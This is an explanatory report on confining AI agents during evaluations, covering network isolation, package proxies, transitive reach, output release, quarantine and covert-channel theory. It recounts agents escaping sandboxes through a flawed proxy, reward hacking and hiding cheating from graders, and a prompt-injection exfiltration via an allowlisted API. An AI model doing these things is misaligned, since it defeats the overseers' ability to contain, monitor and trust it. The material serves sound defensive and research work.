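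Li and colleagues instead keep state for the length of a task. Each task gets a temporary container, and the framework creates the files, accounts and memory entries listed in the task's specification before the agent receives its instructions. Everything the agent changes carries over between a task's sessions, but not to other tasks. This allowed them to test attacks that plant something in one session and trigger it in a later one, and seven of the twelve models ended in an unsafe outcome more than half the time. A fresh environment for each session would have hidden that weakness. But the agent remains exposed to whatever it saved earlier in the task, so this design adds needless risk unless the test needs memory.

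### A file list for one test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can find and repair a flaw in a small web program over two sessions. The agent works on a copy of the program that excludes its version history. After the agent finishes, the evaluator copies the repaired code into a new container and runs the hidden tests there.

| File | Agent's permission | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
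| Task instructions | Read-only | Both sessions |
| Copy of the program's code | Read-write | Both sessions; the evaluator keeps the final version |
| Programming tools and packages | Read-only | Until the evaluator next updates them |
| Agent's notes | Read-write, with a small quota | Both sessions |
| Scratch space | Read-write, with a 2-gigabyte quota | One session |
| Hidden tests and official fix | None; outside the sandbox | As long as the benchmark is in use |
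| Credential for the model | None; outside the sandbox | Until the evaluator revokes it after the task |
| Log of the run | None; the harness writes it outside the sandbox | As long as the evaluator needs the record |

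## Limiting network access

File permissions protect the files on one machine, but an agent with network access can send files elsewhere or attack other people's computers. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the sandbox may contact.

### How traffic leaves a sandbox

Programs usually refer to other computers by name, such as example.org. Before connecting, a program uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to find the matching numerical address. It sends the name to a server called a resolver, which asks other servers, often on the public internet, if it doesn't know the answer. The operating system then checks its routing table, which lists where to send traffic for each range of addresses. If no entry covers the address, the connection fails. A firewall can still block traffic that has a route.

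Pirch and colleagues list firewalls, DNS filters and routing rules as the standard controls. DNS lookups are easy to overlook, but each one sends a message to a server and brings back an answer. A sandbox with no route to the internet can therefore still exchange data with it if the resolver forwards lookups there. One of OpenAI's research models got limited internet access through a misconfigured resolver in September 2026. The company now allows lookups only for approved domains and record types, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*.

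A rule's strength also depends on what enforces it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale of strength from 0 to 4. A rule that programs can ignore, such as a proxy setting, scores 1. Software that the program can't bypass but an operator can reconfigure scores 2. Kernel limits that nobody can undo once they apply score 3, and structural limits score 4. A missing network cable seems the clearest example of a structural limit.

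### Networks with no way out

The strictest option is a physical air gap. No software has to enforce it, and lookups of outside names fail because no resolver on the site can contact the internet. Any test can still run if everything it needs fits on the isolated site. Giving outside evaluators access to the model is harder, because they would need a copy of the weights or have to work in the developer's building.

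A data diode is hardware that passes data in only one direction, which makes it slightly less strict than an air gap. An inward-facing diode could deliver software to a test without giving the agent a way to send anything out. It can't connect a harness to a remote model, because data has to flow both ways between them.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, an older post about protecting AI infrastructure in general, calls "airgap" underspecified and says the term understates the compromises involved when a service depends on connections. OpenAI preferred flexible isolation that lets AI systems work offline.

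The usual substitute is a virtual network with no outside route. The host's kernel or the hypervisor connects the sandbox's machines only to each other. A small internal DNS resolver can supply the names of the practice machines, while lookups for all other names fail. This is enough for a simulated break-in across several computers, or for a programming task whose software is already installed. The harness stays outside the sandbox and keeps its own connection to the model.

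This boundary depends on correct settings, unlike an air gap. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that runs evaluations for AI developers, had told models they had no internet access when a misconfiguration had given them access.

Programming agents that run on a user's own computer also often start without network access. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that denies network access by default and lets the agent write only in its workspace, and permission prompts fell by 84%. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also starts with the network off. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that this rule, which blocks uploads of private data, also blocks legitimate downloads of packages that a project needs.

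Evaluators can build a simulated internet by filling a closed network with saved web pages or imitation services. The internal DNS resolver maps each simulated site's name to the address of a local server. Agents can then practise searching, browsing and using applications, though with some loss of realism. The simulation does not block outside connections, so containment still depends on the network being closed.

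OpenAI has adopted this approach on a large scale, with an "offline world" for its most advanced models that it described in *Securing our frontier model training environment* (23 October 2026). Agents there have browsers, computer-use tools and places to run code, but can communicate only with authorised agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026). OpenAI still needs some outside connections to run and monitor its experiments, Diario TI notes, so the offline world is not an air gap.

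OpenAI directed its own agents to look for ways out. The agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents, OpenAI Is Now Training Its* (2026). This is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

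Invented names in a simulated network can match real domains. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that this happened with a fictional target in the Irregular test. Because the environment could contact the internet, the model attacked the real site, mistaking it for part of the exercise. Evaluators can use names ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet, but a closed network is the more important protection.

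### Networks with a guarded way out

Many tests need software that isn't already installed in the sandbox. An internal package mirror provides it from a server on the evaluator's network. A firewall lets the sandbox contact only that server, and the sandbox's DNS resolver needs to resolve only that server's name. The agent can then install tools during a test without access to the web.

A package mirror that staff fill beforehand needs no internet connection during tests, whereas a package proxy needs one to fetch missing packages on request. OpenAI used a package proxy before July 2026, partly for reliability and partly to keep containers from contacting public package registries directly. Depending on the task, some runs had no internet or tools, while others could use the proxy or WebCache, a service that supplied internet content under central controls. WebCache was not limited to saved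 pages. In May 2026, agents that had accessed the internet through it created a repository on Hugging Face.

An allowlist lets the sandbox reach selected live services, such as a code-hosting site, when a test depends on them. The sandbox sends its requests to a proxy, which forwards requests to listed destinations and refuses the rest. The proxy can also resolve domain names, so the sandbox needs no resolver for public names.

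The proxy needs a firewall or routing rule to block direct connections, since programs can ignore their proxy settings. One user inspected an agent's container and described such a design in a post on longform.social. The container had a route only to its own small subnet, and its DNS resolver handled only the cloud provider's internal names, so a program that ignored the proxy would not have reached the internet. This is one person's account of one product, but the design is sound.

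The rules also have to cover every channel the agent can use. If the allowlist applies to the browser but not to email or shell commands, the agent can use those instead. Of the four agent runtimes that Pirch and colleagues studied, only NemoClaw filtered all of these channels. Another had an allowlist for its tools, and the other two had no network filter.

Even a good list can't limit network access if the sandbox doesn't start. GitLab, which makes software-development tools, warns customers that the rules for its agent sandbox are easy to get wrong. The sandbox always permits four destinations, including the customer's own GitLab server. If the sandbox can't start, the agent's job by default runs without it, and the only sign is a warning in the log. Administrators can now make such jobs fail instead, as an evaluator of dangerous models should want, although GitLab can't guarantee this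 for projects that supply their own container image.

The loosest option is open access with logging. The agent can connect to any destination, so it can attempt almost any task a person could do online. The log limits damage only if a person or program reads it quickly enough to stop the run. UK AISI gave agents internet access in a cyber evaluation to give them the tools of a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents acted against real systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its internet controls and added real-time monitoring before resuming most evaluation work.

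### Transitive reach

A sandbox can affect more than its list of permitted connections shows, because the services it contacts can be made to contact others for it. Its transitive reach is everything it can contact, either directly or through a chain of such services, however long.

A sandbox may have an indirect path to the internet even when a firewall blocks direct connections. For example, it may be able to connect to a package proxy, which can connect to the internet. An evaluator who tries to load a web page from inside the sandbox sees the attempt fail and may wrongly conclude that the sandbox is offline.

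If the agent requests a package that the proxy hasn't stored, the proxy downloads it from a public registry and passes it on. The sandbox sends nothing directly to the internet, but it causes the proxy to send a request containing a package name that the agent chose. The registry is therefore within the sandbox's transitive reach even when the proxy is working normally.

If the proxy has a flaw that lets a caller choose any address, the agent can use the proxy to reach the whole internet, even though the firewall rule still works as intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through a package proxy by using flaws that neither OpenAI nor the proxy's maker had known about.

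What the proxy can contact therefore matters as much as what the sandbox can:

| Proxy's own connections | Sandbox's reach if the proxy works as intended | Sandbox's reach if the agent controls the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| The whole internet | The proxy and the registries it uses | The whole internet |
| Two package registries | The proxy and both registries | The proxy, both registries and anything they can be made to contact |
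| None during the test; staff fill it beforehand | The proxy | The proxy |

GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) draws the same lesson from OpenAI's case, that a workload can reach whatever is accessible from any allowlisted destination it takes over. It advises operators to limit the proxy to the registries it serves and to block functions that package downloads never need, such as administration. It also advises them to watch for unusual traffic and to give any internal service that untrusted code can contact the same protection as one exposed to the public internet.

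The last column of the table is a worst case that doesn't account for how hard the proxy is to take over. It is the safer planning assumption for a model that can find zero-days, though it would be too pessimistic for an ordinary program. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has since redrawn its network boundaries so that one compromised workload can't by itself give access to the internet or to internal networks.

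### The approved domain in Claude Cowork

Data can also leave through a service that has not been compromised. Claude Cowork must contact Anthropic's application programming interface (API) to work, so its allowlist included the API's address. An outside party reported to Anthropic that an attacker could exploit this access.

The attack began with a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the key to upload them through the API to the attacker's account. The proxy let the traffic through because the API was on its list of allowed destinations.

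Anthropic fixed this with another proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session. It also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere, which reduces the sandbox's transitive reach. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. However, an agent that took over the guest kernel could presumably interfere with the proxy, since it runs inside the guest.

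The company now treats each allowlist entry as permission to use every function available at that address. It had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but allowing access to the API had also allowed uploads to anyone's account. Similarly, an evaluator who allowlists a code-hosting site so that an agent can download a project may also have allowed the agent to publish one. To permit only the download, the proxy has to inspect the request as well as the address, which means decrypting the traffic first if the connection is encrypted.

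Anthropic also counts the case as evidence that custom-built components are weaker than established ones, since its hypervisor and gVisor held while its own proxy failed. This is only partly convincing, because the proxy applied its rule correctly, and a widely used product with the same rule would also have allowed the upload.

### The dispute over package access

After OpenAI's agents escaped through the package proxy, critics asked why the sandbox was connected to a proxy at all. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary" for obtaining software. He proposed that the agent send its request to an outside operator, either a person or another agent, who would put the packages in a read-only location. He added that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a data diode.

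Others also favoured physical measures. Gold quotes Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in *What went wrong*. Ji suggested that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug into the network there. She also wanted a manual way to cut off a model's network access during risky tests. Alspach (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* that security experts think air-gapped tests may be essential for models with the strongest hacking abilities.

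OpenAI defended the old design by saying that some tasks needed packages or browsing, and that a controlled service was safer than direct access. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* relays a post by an anonymous security engineer at the company, who explained that training runs depend on many tools and resources and that thousands of researchers constantly build and change the environments. The engineer still thinks the problem can be solved, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, objected specifically to physical separation, arguing that it would in effect mean stationing research teams inside data centres. He doubted that the added security would justify the burden on a company that did it alone.

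Adler's objection doesn't refute Keirstead's point about packages, because people can load software before a test without moving to a data centre. Keirstead's scheme has difficulty with requests that come up partway through a test or training run. A person could handle these for a few evaluations but would struggle with thousands of simultaneous training runs. An outside agent could handle more, but the sandbox would then be sending messages to something with internet access, much as it did with the proxy.

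If a large package mirror is filled in advance, the agent can choose freely from its packages, and no service has to fetch anything from the internet during the run. Some tests will fail because the mirror lacks the newest or most obscure packages, but this still seems the better option for most evaluations.

OpenAI has moved much closer to its critics' position on browsing. Immediately after the July attack, it paused frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools, then reviewed each workload separately. By October it had concluded that neither training nor "most evaluation" needed the live internet. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its policy. OpenAI intends to keep its restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but Engadget notes that it hasn't said what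 those safeguards would be.

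## Handling dangerous outputs that leave the sandbox

A closed network stops an agent from sending anything out, but the evaluator still has to take something out to learn how the test went. The outputs can include a score, a transcript (the record of a model's messages, reasoning and tool calls in one run) and any file or program the agent made. If the run is part of training, it also changes the model's weights. The evaluator can limit a score to very little information. Weights are the hardest output to handle, because nobody can yet inspect them and list what the model has learned.

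### A score, a form or the whole transcript

One way to compare release formats is to count the possible messages each could carry. A message with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, so a single pass or fail result carries at most one bit. ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that OpenAI has used, gives a total score from 0 to 898. That score has 899 possible values, so it carries just under 10 bits. Releasing a pass or fail result for every task would release up to 898 bits, or about 112 bytes, which is enough for several passwords. A transcript of a million characters, at eight bits per character, carries up to 8 million bits.

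This count limits how much information an agent could smuggle out, but it is a poor measure of harm. One wrong "fail" on a test of weapons knowledge could lead a developer to release a model it should have held back.

A score alone also doesn't show a reviewer how the model earned it. In one training task described by OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the environment that held the original and submitted an exact copy, and the scoring software rewarded it. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the model could reconstruct the library. A failing score is also ambiguous, because the task may have been impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks have never been solved by any model, and the people who built the set say that some may be impossible.

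A fixed-format report gives the reviewer more information. It is a form whose answers are numbers or choices from a list, and it can record how many attempts the model had, which tools it could use, whether its safeguards were off, and whether anyone checked for cheating. Twenty questions with 16 possible answers each carry at most 80 bits of information. Adding a comment box removes that limit. The form is more trustworthy if a person or program outside the sandbox fills it in.

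*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for what reports on chemical and biological benchmark tests should contain. It responds to model reports that leave out how the developer ran the tests, what the results were, or how the results affected the developer's judgement of the model. Outsiders can also use the standard to grade a report. It lists what to disclose but doesn't limit how much, so a developer worried about leaks would also have to restrict the answers.

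Only the transcript shows how the model reached its result. OpenAI learned that cheating had become more common during training by reviewing millions of runs, including the models' written reasoning. The transcript may also contain working attack code, a stolen credential or instructions for making a weapon.

Some of the text that leaves a sandbox may be meant to mislead whatever reads it. OpenAI's models sometimes tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. OpenAI also observed attempts to alter tool records, but none changed the logs its graders and monitors finally saw, and it found little sign that the models tried to fool human reviewers. Even a complete log can be uninformative. Anthropic warns that after planted text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

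| Release | What a reviewer learns | What harm can pass |
|---|---|---|
| One pass-or-fail bit | Whether the scorer accepted the result | Almost no content, though a wrong result can mislead a decision |
| Fixed-format report | The result, the test conditions and any check for cheating | Whatever the permitted answers can express |
| Full transcript | How the model got the result, including failed attempts and shortcuts | Anything the model wrote or read, including text that could influence another AI system |

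An evaluator can use different formats for different people. For most dangerous-capability tests, it is probably best to let a few people read the transcripts under restrictions and give everyone else the form.

### Quarantine and restricted reading

Files need more care than scores because someone may run them. Quarantine means putting a file in storage where nobody can execute it or pass it on until a reviewer has decided what to do with it. The reviewer opens it in a new sandbox with no network connection and destroys that sandbox afterwards. Often the reviewer needs only a fact about the file, such as how many hidden tests a program passes, so the file can stay where it is. Reviewers should treat an unfamiliar file as dangerous even after a scan finds nothing, because no check can reliably recognise every harmful program.

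Files that agents leave behind can be useful to later agents as well as to people. According to OpenAI, on 19 July 2026 agents running a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a shared package store. They used these to regain administrator access to the store without repeating the original break-in.

Restricted reading limits who can open a transcript or file, and those limits have to cover software as well as people. After the exercise in which a disguised prompt got Claude to send out a colleague's credentials, Anthropic staff pasted the prompt into the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack and might have taken the prompt as an instruction.

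The staff added a canary string to the thread, a distinctive piece of text that could help them notice if an agent repeated the message elsewhere. A canary doesn't stop an agent from obeying the message, though. It would have been safer to describe the prompt in the chat and keep the prompt itself in a file that no agent could open.

Sometimes an AI system has to read dangerous material, for instance when there are too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic suggests giving the raw text to a subordinate agent that returns structured facts to the main agent. These facts form a fixed-format report, which fails in a similar way if the format allows free text. Anthropic adds that the main agent may trust the subordinate's answer too much because it appears to come from a colleague, and an attacker who has misled the subordinate could exploit that trust.

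Encryption protects a transcript in storage or on its way to a reviewer. It doesn't restrict what an authorised reader does after decrypting the transcript, and it gives no protection from an agent that can get the key. Claude's decryption of a benchmark's answer key, mentioned earlier, shows the risk of encrypting test material but leaving the means of decrypting it nearby.

Deletion works well for temporary files that nobody needs, but deleting transcripts destroys evidence that investigators may need later. OpenAI, for example, could not have traced the growth of cheating across runs if it had deleted their transcripts. A reasonable rule is to delete temporary files immediately and keep transcripts encrypted, with access limited to a few people, for as long as someone might need to investigate.

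### A list of toxic molecules

In an early example from chemistry, the hazard was entirely in the output. In 2022 the drug-discovery company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published an experiment it had prepared for a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons. Ekins wrote the article with Fabio Urbina and two others, and he reproduces part of it in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

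The company's model proposed new molecules as possible drugs and normally avoided toxic ones. The researchers made it favour toxicity instead. In less than six hours on the company's own server, it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, and others were new molecules predicted to be more toxic than the known agents.

These were predictions, and nobody made the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, explains that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a model but did not establish whether the new molecules were toxic. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear of AI-invented chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that we already have enough such weapons. This is a fair reason to doubt that the list would have added much to a weapons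 programme, but it doesn't make the list safe to publish.

A sandbox would not have helped here, so protection depended on what the researchers released. Their article resembled a fixed-format report, giving the running time, the number of molecules and a comparison of predicted toxicity. They withheld details of the method from readers but let the journal's reviewers see them. According to Ekins, the Swiss laboratory that ran the conference approved the text before submission, and the editor and reviewers then cut details beyond those the researchers had already removed. The article still came out by accident, before anyone told the researchers.

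Withholding the molecules kept the most specific information out of circulation, but the summary still fully conveyed the most important finding, that the redirection was easy. Deleting the file would have been similarly limited, because the researchers would still have known how to produce another. In his slides, Ekins credits the publication with drawing more people into work on such misuse, and also asks whether it should have been published at all.

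### Managed access to redesigned toxins

Publishing only a summary works badly when other people need the withheld data to fix something. This problem arose in a study of DNA synthesis companies, which make DNA to order and screen the orders for dangerous sequences. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used open-source AI software to redesign proteins of concern, including toxins. The study, done entirely on computers, found that the screening tools could not reliably detect the redesigned versions and missed thousands of them. The researchers then developed patches that greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to work like the originals.

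Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, written by the company's chief scientific officer, describes ten months of confidential work with partners including synthesis companies and biosecurity organisations. The team delayed publication until patches for a hole in the screening were in wide use. Before then, even a one-bit result would have been dangerous, because an attacker could have learned from it that the hole existed. The same result was much less dangerous after the patches.

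The data and code remained sensitive. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, some of whom wanted everything published so that others could reproduce the work, while others wanted much less published. The team settled on managed access, run by the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. IBBIS staff sort the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through technical data to the most sensitive software. Applicants give their name, affiliation and purpose, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers each request. Successful applicants sign terms of use that include non-disclosure.

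Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, another organisation can take over if IBBIS closes, and an endowment from the team pays for storage and distribution. Microsoft believes that *Science*, which published the study, is the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information.

Managed access suits reviewers who need to repeat an analysis, since they couldn't do that with only a score or a form. Its weakness is that once a recipient has been approved and has a copy, only a contract prevents further sharing. The scheme also can't restrict design software that is already open source. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello, published by the biosecurity organisation NTI\|bio, to manage access to biological AI tools themselves according to their risk. That would help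 more with new tools than with ones people have already downloaded.

AI companies face the same choice with their own biological tests. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts test information into what the public may see, what only trusted experts may see and what the company should keep to itself. Information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it more widely is appropriate. The brief also considers attention hazards, where publicity directs people towards a danger, as the 2022 chemistry article might have done.

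Where possible, it is better to design the test so that its output is less dangerous. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues followed up the toxin study with laboratory experiments on harmless stand-ins, reported in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. An evaluator can similarly ask a model to plan work on a safe substance that poses comparable difficulties. The drawback is that the evaluator must then infer the model's skill with the dangerous substance from its skill with the safe one.

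### Behaviour that leaves through training

None of these controls on reading applies directly to a training update, which takes effect without anyone reading it.

OpenAI found the following incident in the training history of the research model that later did most of the hacking in the attack on Hugging Face. A task told an agent to publish a post on a practice social-media site and set its "updated" time to a particular value, but the site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, discovered that its browser had far more privileges than the task required, and used them to change the time. It received a positive reward for this.

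This was not an isolated case. OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning from one of the model's training runs and found that attempts to explore or exploit systems outside the task increased as training went on. These attempts were especially common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly the same, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

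The rise alone doesn't prove that the rewards caused it, since a model also becomes more capable during training and may just get better at exploring. But OpenAI knows that some of the probing earned rewards, and reinforcement learning is designed to make rewarded behaviour more frequent. There is also some evidence that the habit continued after its original setting changed. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service that agents had used as a message board, agents running the research model, whose training had overlapped with the old board's existence, created a new board by another method. They might have thought of it independently, but deleting the old files evidently did not remove the tendency.

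It is best to stop such an output before the model trains on it. A developer can check transcripts for rule-breaking and withhold the reward or discard the run. OpenAI says the boundary is hard to draw because it often wants agents to find unexpected shortcuts. It now plans to set severity thresholds for intervening during a training run. It also plans to test models it never releases, including teachers in distillation, where developers train one model on another's outputs. Without such tests, a bad habit might pass to a new model that was never in the original sandbox.

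After the update, the developer has to control the checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. By 23 July 2026 OpenAI had shut down all work using the affected family of research models and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a little-used checkpoint from the same family that the earlier sweep had missed. It put the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them again under new keys. Rekeying does not protect a copy that the developer failed to find, because the old key still opens it.

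## Arguments and proofs about whether confinement can be complete

Most controls on an AI system cover only the routes out that somebody thought of. Locking down a model's weights, for example, fails if the developer overlooks one copy. Since the 1970s, computer scientists have asked whether any set of controls could cover every route. In principle, controls can completely confine a program that never has to send anything out, but complete confinement becomes less certain with each thing the operator lets the program send.

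### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Suppose a stranger's tax program has to read the customer's accounts. Lampson wanted a way to run it that would keep the accounts from its owner, even if the owner had written the program to steal them. He sorted the possible leaks by the kind of channel they use:

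- Storage is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, then or later. The program might save the accounts in a file that its owner can open.
- Legitimate channels carry what the program is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for using the program, because the owner has to see it and the program could encode data in the amount.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information. The program might alternate between heavy calculation and heavy disk use, and another program on the same machine could detect the pattern from changes in its own speed.

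Test sandboxes have storage, legitimate and covert channels. The package store where OpenAI's agents left messages was a storage channel, and a transcript is a legitimate channel. The timing signals that Abdollahi and colleagues could not remove from Airlock are covert channels.

A program can leak data using very little storage. Some systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another has it open. Lampson pointed out that on such a system, a program with permission only to read can send one bit by opening a file or leaving it closed. The owner's program learns which by trying to write to the file.

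The simplest remedy is total isolation, in which the confined program never calls another program. Few useful programs can work that way, so Lampson set conditions for those that do make calls. Under his transitivity rule, any program that a confined program calls must also be confined unless the customer trusts it. Masking requires that the customer determine everything that appears on the legitimate and covert channels, for instance by fixing the bill in advance. Enforcement requires the supervisor, the trusted system software, to make the covert channels match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk activity.

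OpenAI's package proxy shows how the transitivity rule can fail in practice. The confined agents used an unconfined proxy, which the rule permits if the proxy is trustworthy. This proxy was not trustworthy, because it had flaws that nobody knew about.

Lampson's conditions are possible to satisfy, but they assume that the supervisor works correctly and that its designers know every channel. The second assumption is harder to justify. For example, the weakness behind Meltdown had been in processors for many years before researchers published it in 2018.

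Mathematical proof can remove part of the doubt about confinement. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, a kernel of fewer than 10,000 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. A further proof in 2013 showed that a suitably configured seL4 stops programs in one partition from leaking data to another through kernel-managed storage. That proof assumes the hardware works correctly and excludes timing channels, so it covers Lampson's storage channels much better than his covert channels.

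### How much a covert channel can carry

Lampson recognised that full enforcement might take too many resources. His less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate, which can be measured using Claude Shannon's information theory.

Let X be the signal that the sender chooses and Y what the receiver observes. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the number of bits by which observing Y reduces the receiver's uncertainty about X. The channel's capacity C is the largest value that the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each signal:

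C = max I(X;Y), taken over all probability distributions p(x)

A channel with two possible signals and no errors has a capacity of 1 bit per use. If random noise flips 11% of the signals, the capacity falls to about 0.5 bits. The sender can still deliver a message almost without error by adding redundancy, using roughly twice as many signals. Adding noise therefore slows a covert channel without closing it.

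In a timing channel the signals differ in length, so capacity per unit of time is more useful than capacity per use. Shannon worked out the case without noise in 1948. Suppose the confined program can make a request last either 1 unit of time or 2, and an observer can tell which. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that exactly fill t units. Each one ends with either a short signal or a long one, so

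N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

This gives 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 messages for the first five values of t, which are Fibonacci numbers. As t grows, the factor by which each extra unit of time multiplies the number of possible messages approaches 1.618, so each unit adds log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits. To reach that rate, the sender has to use the short signal about 62% of the time. Using both signals equally often is simpler and gives 1 bit per 1.5 units of time, or about 0.67 bits per unit, which is close to the maximum.

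If the supervisor makes every request last 2 units, the durations carry no information. The average request then takes a third longer than it would with an equal mix of signals.

How much a leak matters depends on how much data the agent is trying to send. A strong encryption key is 256 bits long. The weights of a model with 500 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte.

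| Channel rate | Time to leak a 256-bit key | Time to leak a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 256 seconds | About 250,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | About a quarter of a second | About 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Less than a thousandth of a second | About 93 days |
| 1 billion bits per second | Less than a millionth of a second | About 2 hours 13 minutes |

If a thousand sandboxes each leaked a different part of a model's weights at 1 bit per second, leaking the full weights would still take about 250 years. Limiting the leak rate is therefore a good defence for weights, but it works poorly for keys because they are much shorter. Under the US Department of Defense's 1985 criteria for secure computers, channels below 1 bit per second were acceptable in most settings, yet such a channel could leak a modern key in minutes. It is better for an evaluator to keep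 keys out of the sandbox than to look for every slow channel.

Capacity is also a theoretical maximum, which makes it hard to test. If an evaluator's attempt sends 0.1 bits per second, a better encoding might send more. The number of bits also doesn't measure importance, since a single bit is enough to tell a waiting program to start.

### The undecidability argument

Lampson asked whether a program could leak data. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, asked whether a container could stop a highly capable machine from harming people, and argued that no computer program can guarantee it. Their argument has four premises:

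1. A superintelligent machine can run any program that an ordinary computer can run.
2. Harm is a consequence of running some program on some input, and the input can include a description of the world.
3. Containment requires a procedure that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running that program would harm people. The container stops the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no.
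4. At least one program would certainly harm people, while simulating an arbitrary program does no harm in itself.

For any program T and any input, we can build a larger program that simulates T on that input and, if T finishes, runs the harmful program. The larger program harms people exactly when T finishes. We could therefore use the procedure in premise 3 to determine, for every program and input, whether the program finishes. This is the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure solves it for all programs. So the procedure in premise 3 cannot exist.

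The deduction is sound, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. It proves that no judge can be right about every program, but leaves open whether a judge could be right about the particular program an evaluator wants to test. It also assumes idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so in principle an observer could always work out whether a program will finish. This is impractical, because a single gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of about 8.6 billion possible states. A time limit helps more, because if the operator destroys the sandbox after an hour, it no longer matters whether the program would have run for ever.

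The main objection is to premise 3, because a sandbox can block actions without deciding whether a program is harmful. Page tables keep a process out of the host's memory whatever its purpose, and a network with no outside route blocks helpful and harmful messages alike. The theorem rules out only a container that both stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run. It therefore doesn't apply to sandboxes, which all block some harmless programs.

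Sandboxes can also enforce rules more selective than total isolation. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider described which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it. These are rules that are broken at a definite moment, such as "never open this file" or "never send data after reading this folder". The monitor can detect a violation using only the program's history so far and its next action.

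Strands Box, a sandbox that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in October 2026, works this way. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), it sends an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one record of events. The checkpoints block anything they examine unless a rule permits it. A rule can allow an agent to publish code only after the tests pass, or limit its payments to $100 a day. Checking such a rule takes simple arithmetic on the record, and the halting problem does not prevent it.

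Marc Brooker of AWS, who also worked on Firecracker, acknowledges that Strands Box has a larger trusted computing base (the code that must be correct for the rules to hold) than the alternatives. It includes complicated interpreters, and bugs there could let an agent bypass the rules. Schneider's result is also limited, because whether a program leaks a secret depends on what it would have done if the secret had been different, and no monitor can determine that by watching one run. Rules about actions therefore don't eliminate Lampson's covert channels.

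### What returns when the outputs leave

Defenders of the undecidability argument can reasonably reply that the sandbox only postpones deciding what is harmful until someone wants to use what the agent made. If an agent writes a program and the evaluator runs it on an ordinary computer, the sandbox's page tables no longer restrict it. Someone has to decide whether that program is harmful, and no general method can do that for every program.

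Confinement can fail when a user opens an agent's workspace with ordinary programming tools. OpenAI warns that an agent in its Codex sandbox could alter a locally installed tool, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox. OpenAI cites this risk as a reason to combine the sandbox with training that makes the model less likely to attempt this.

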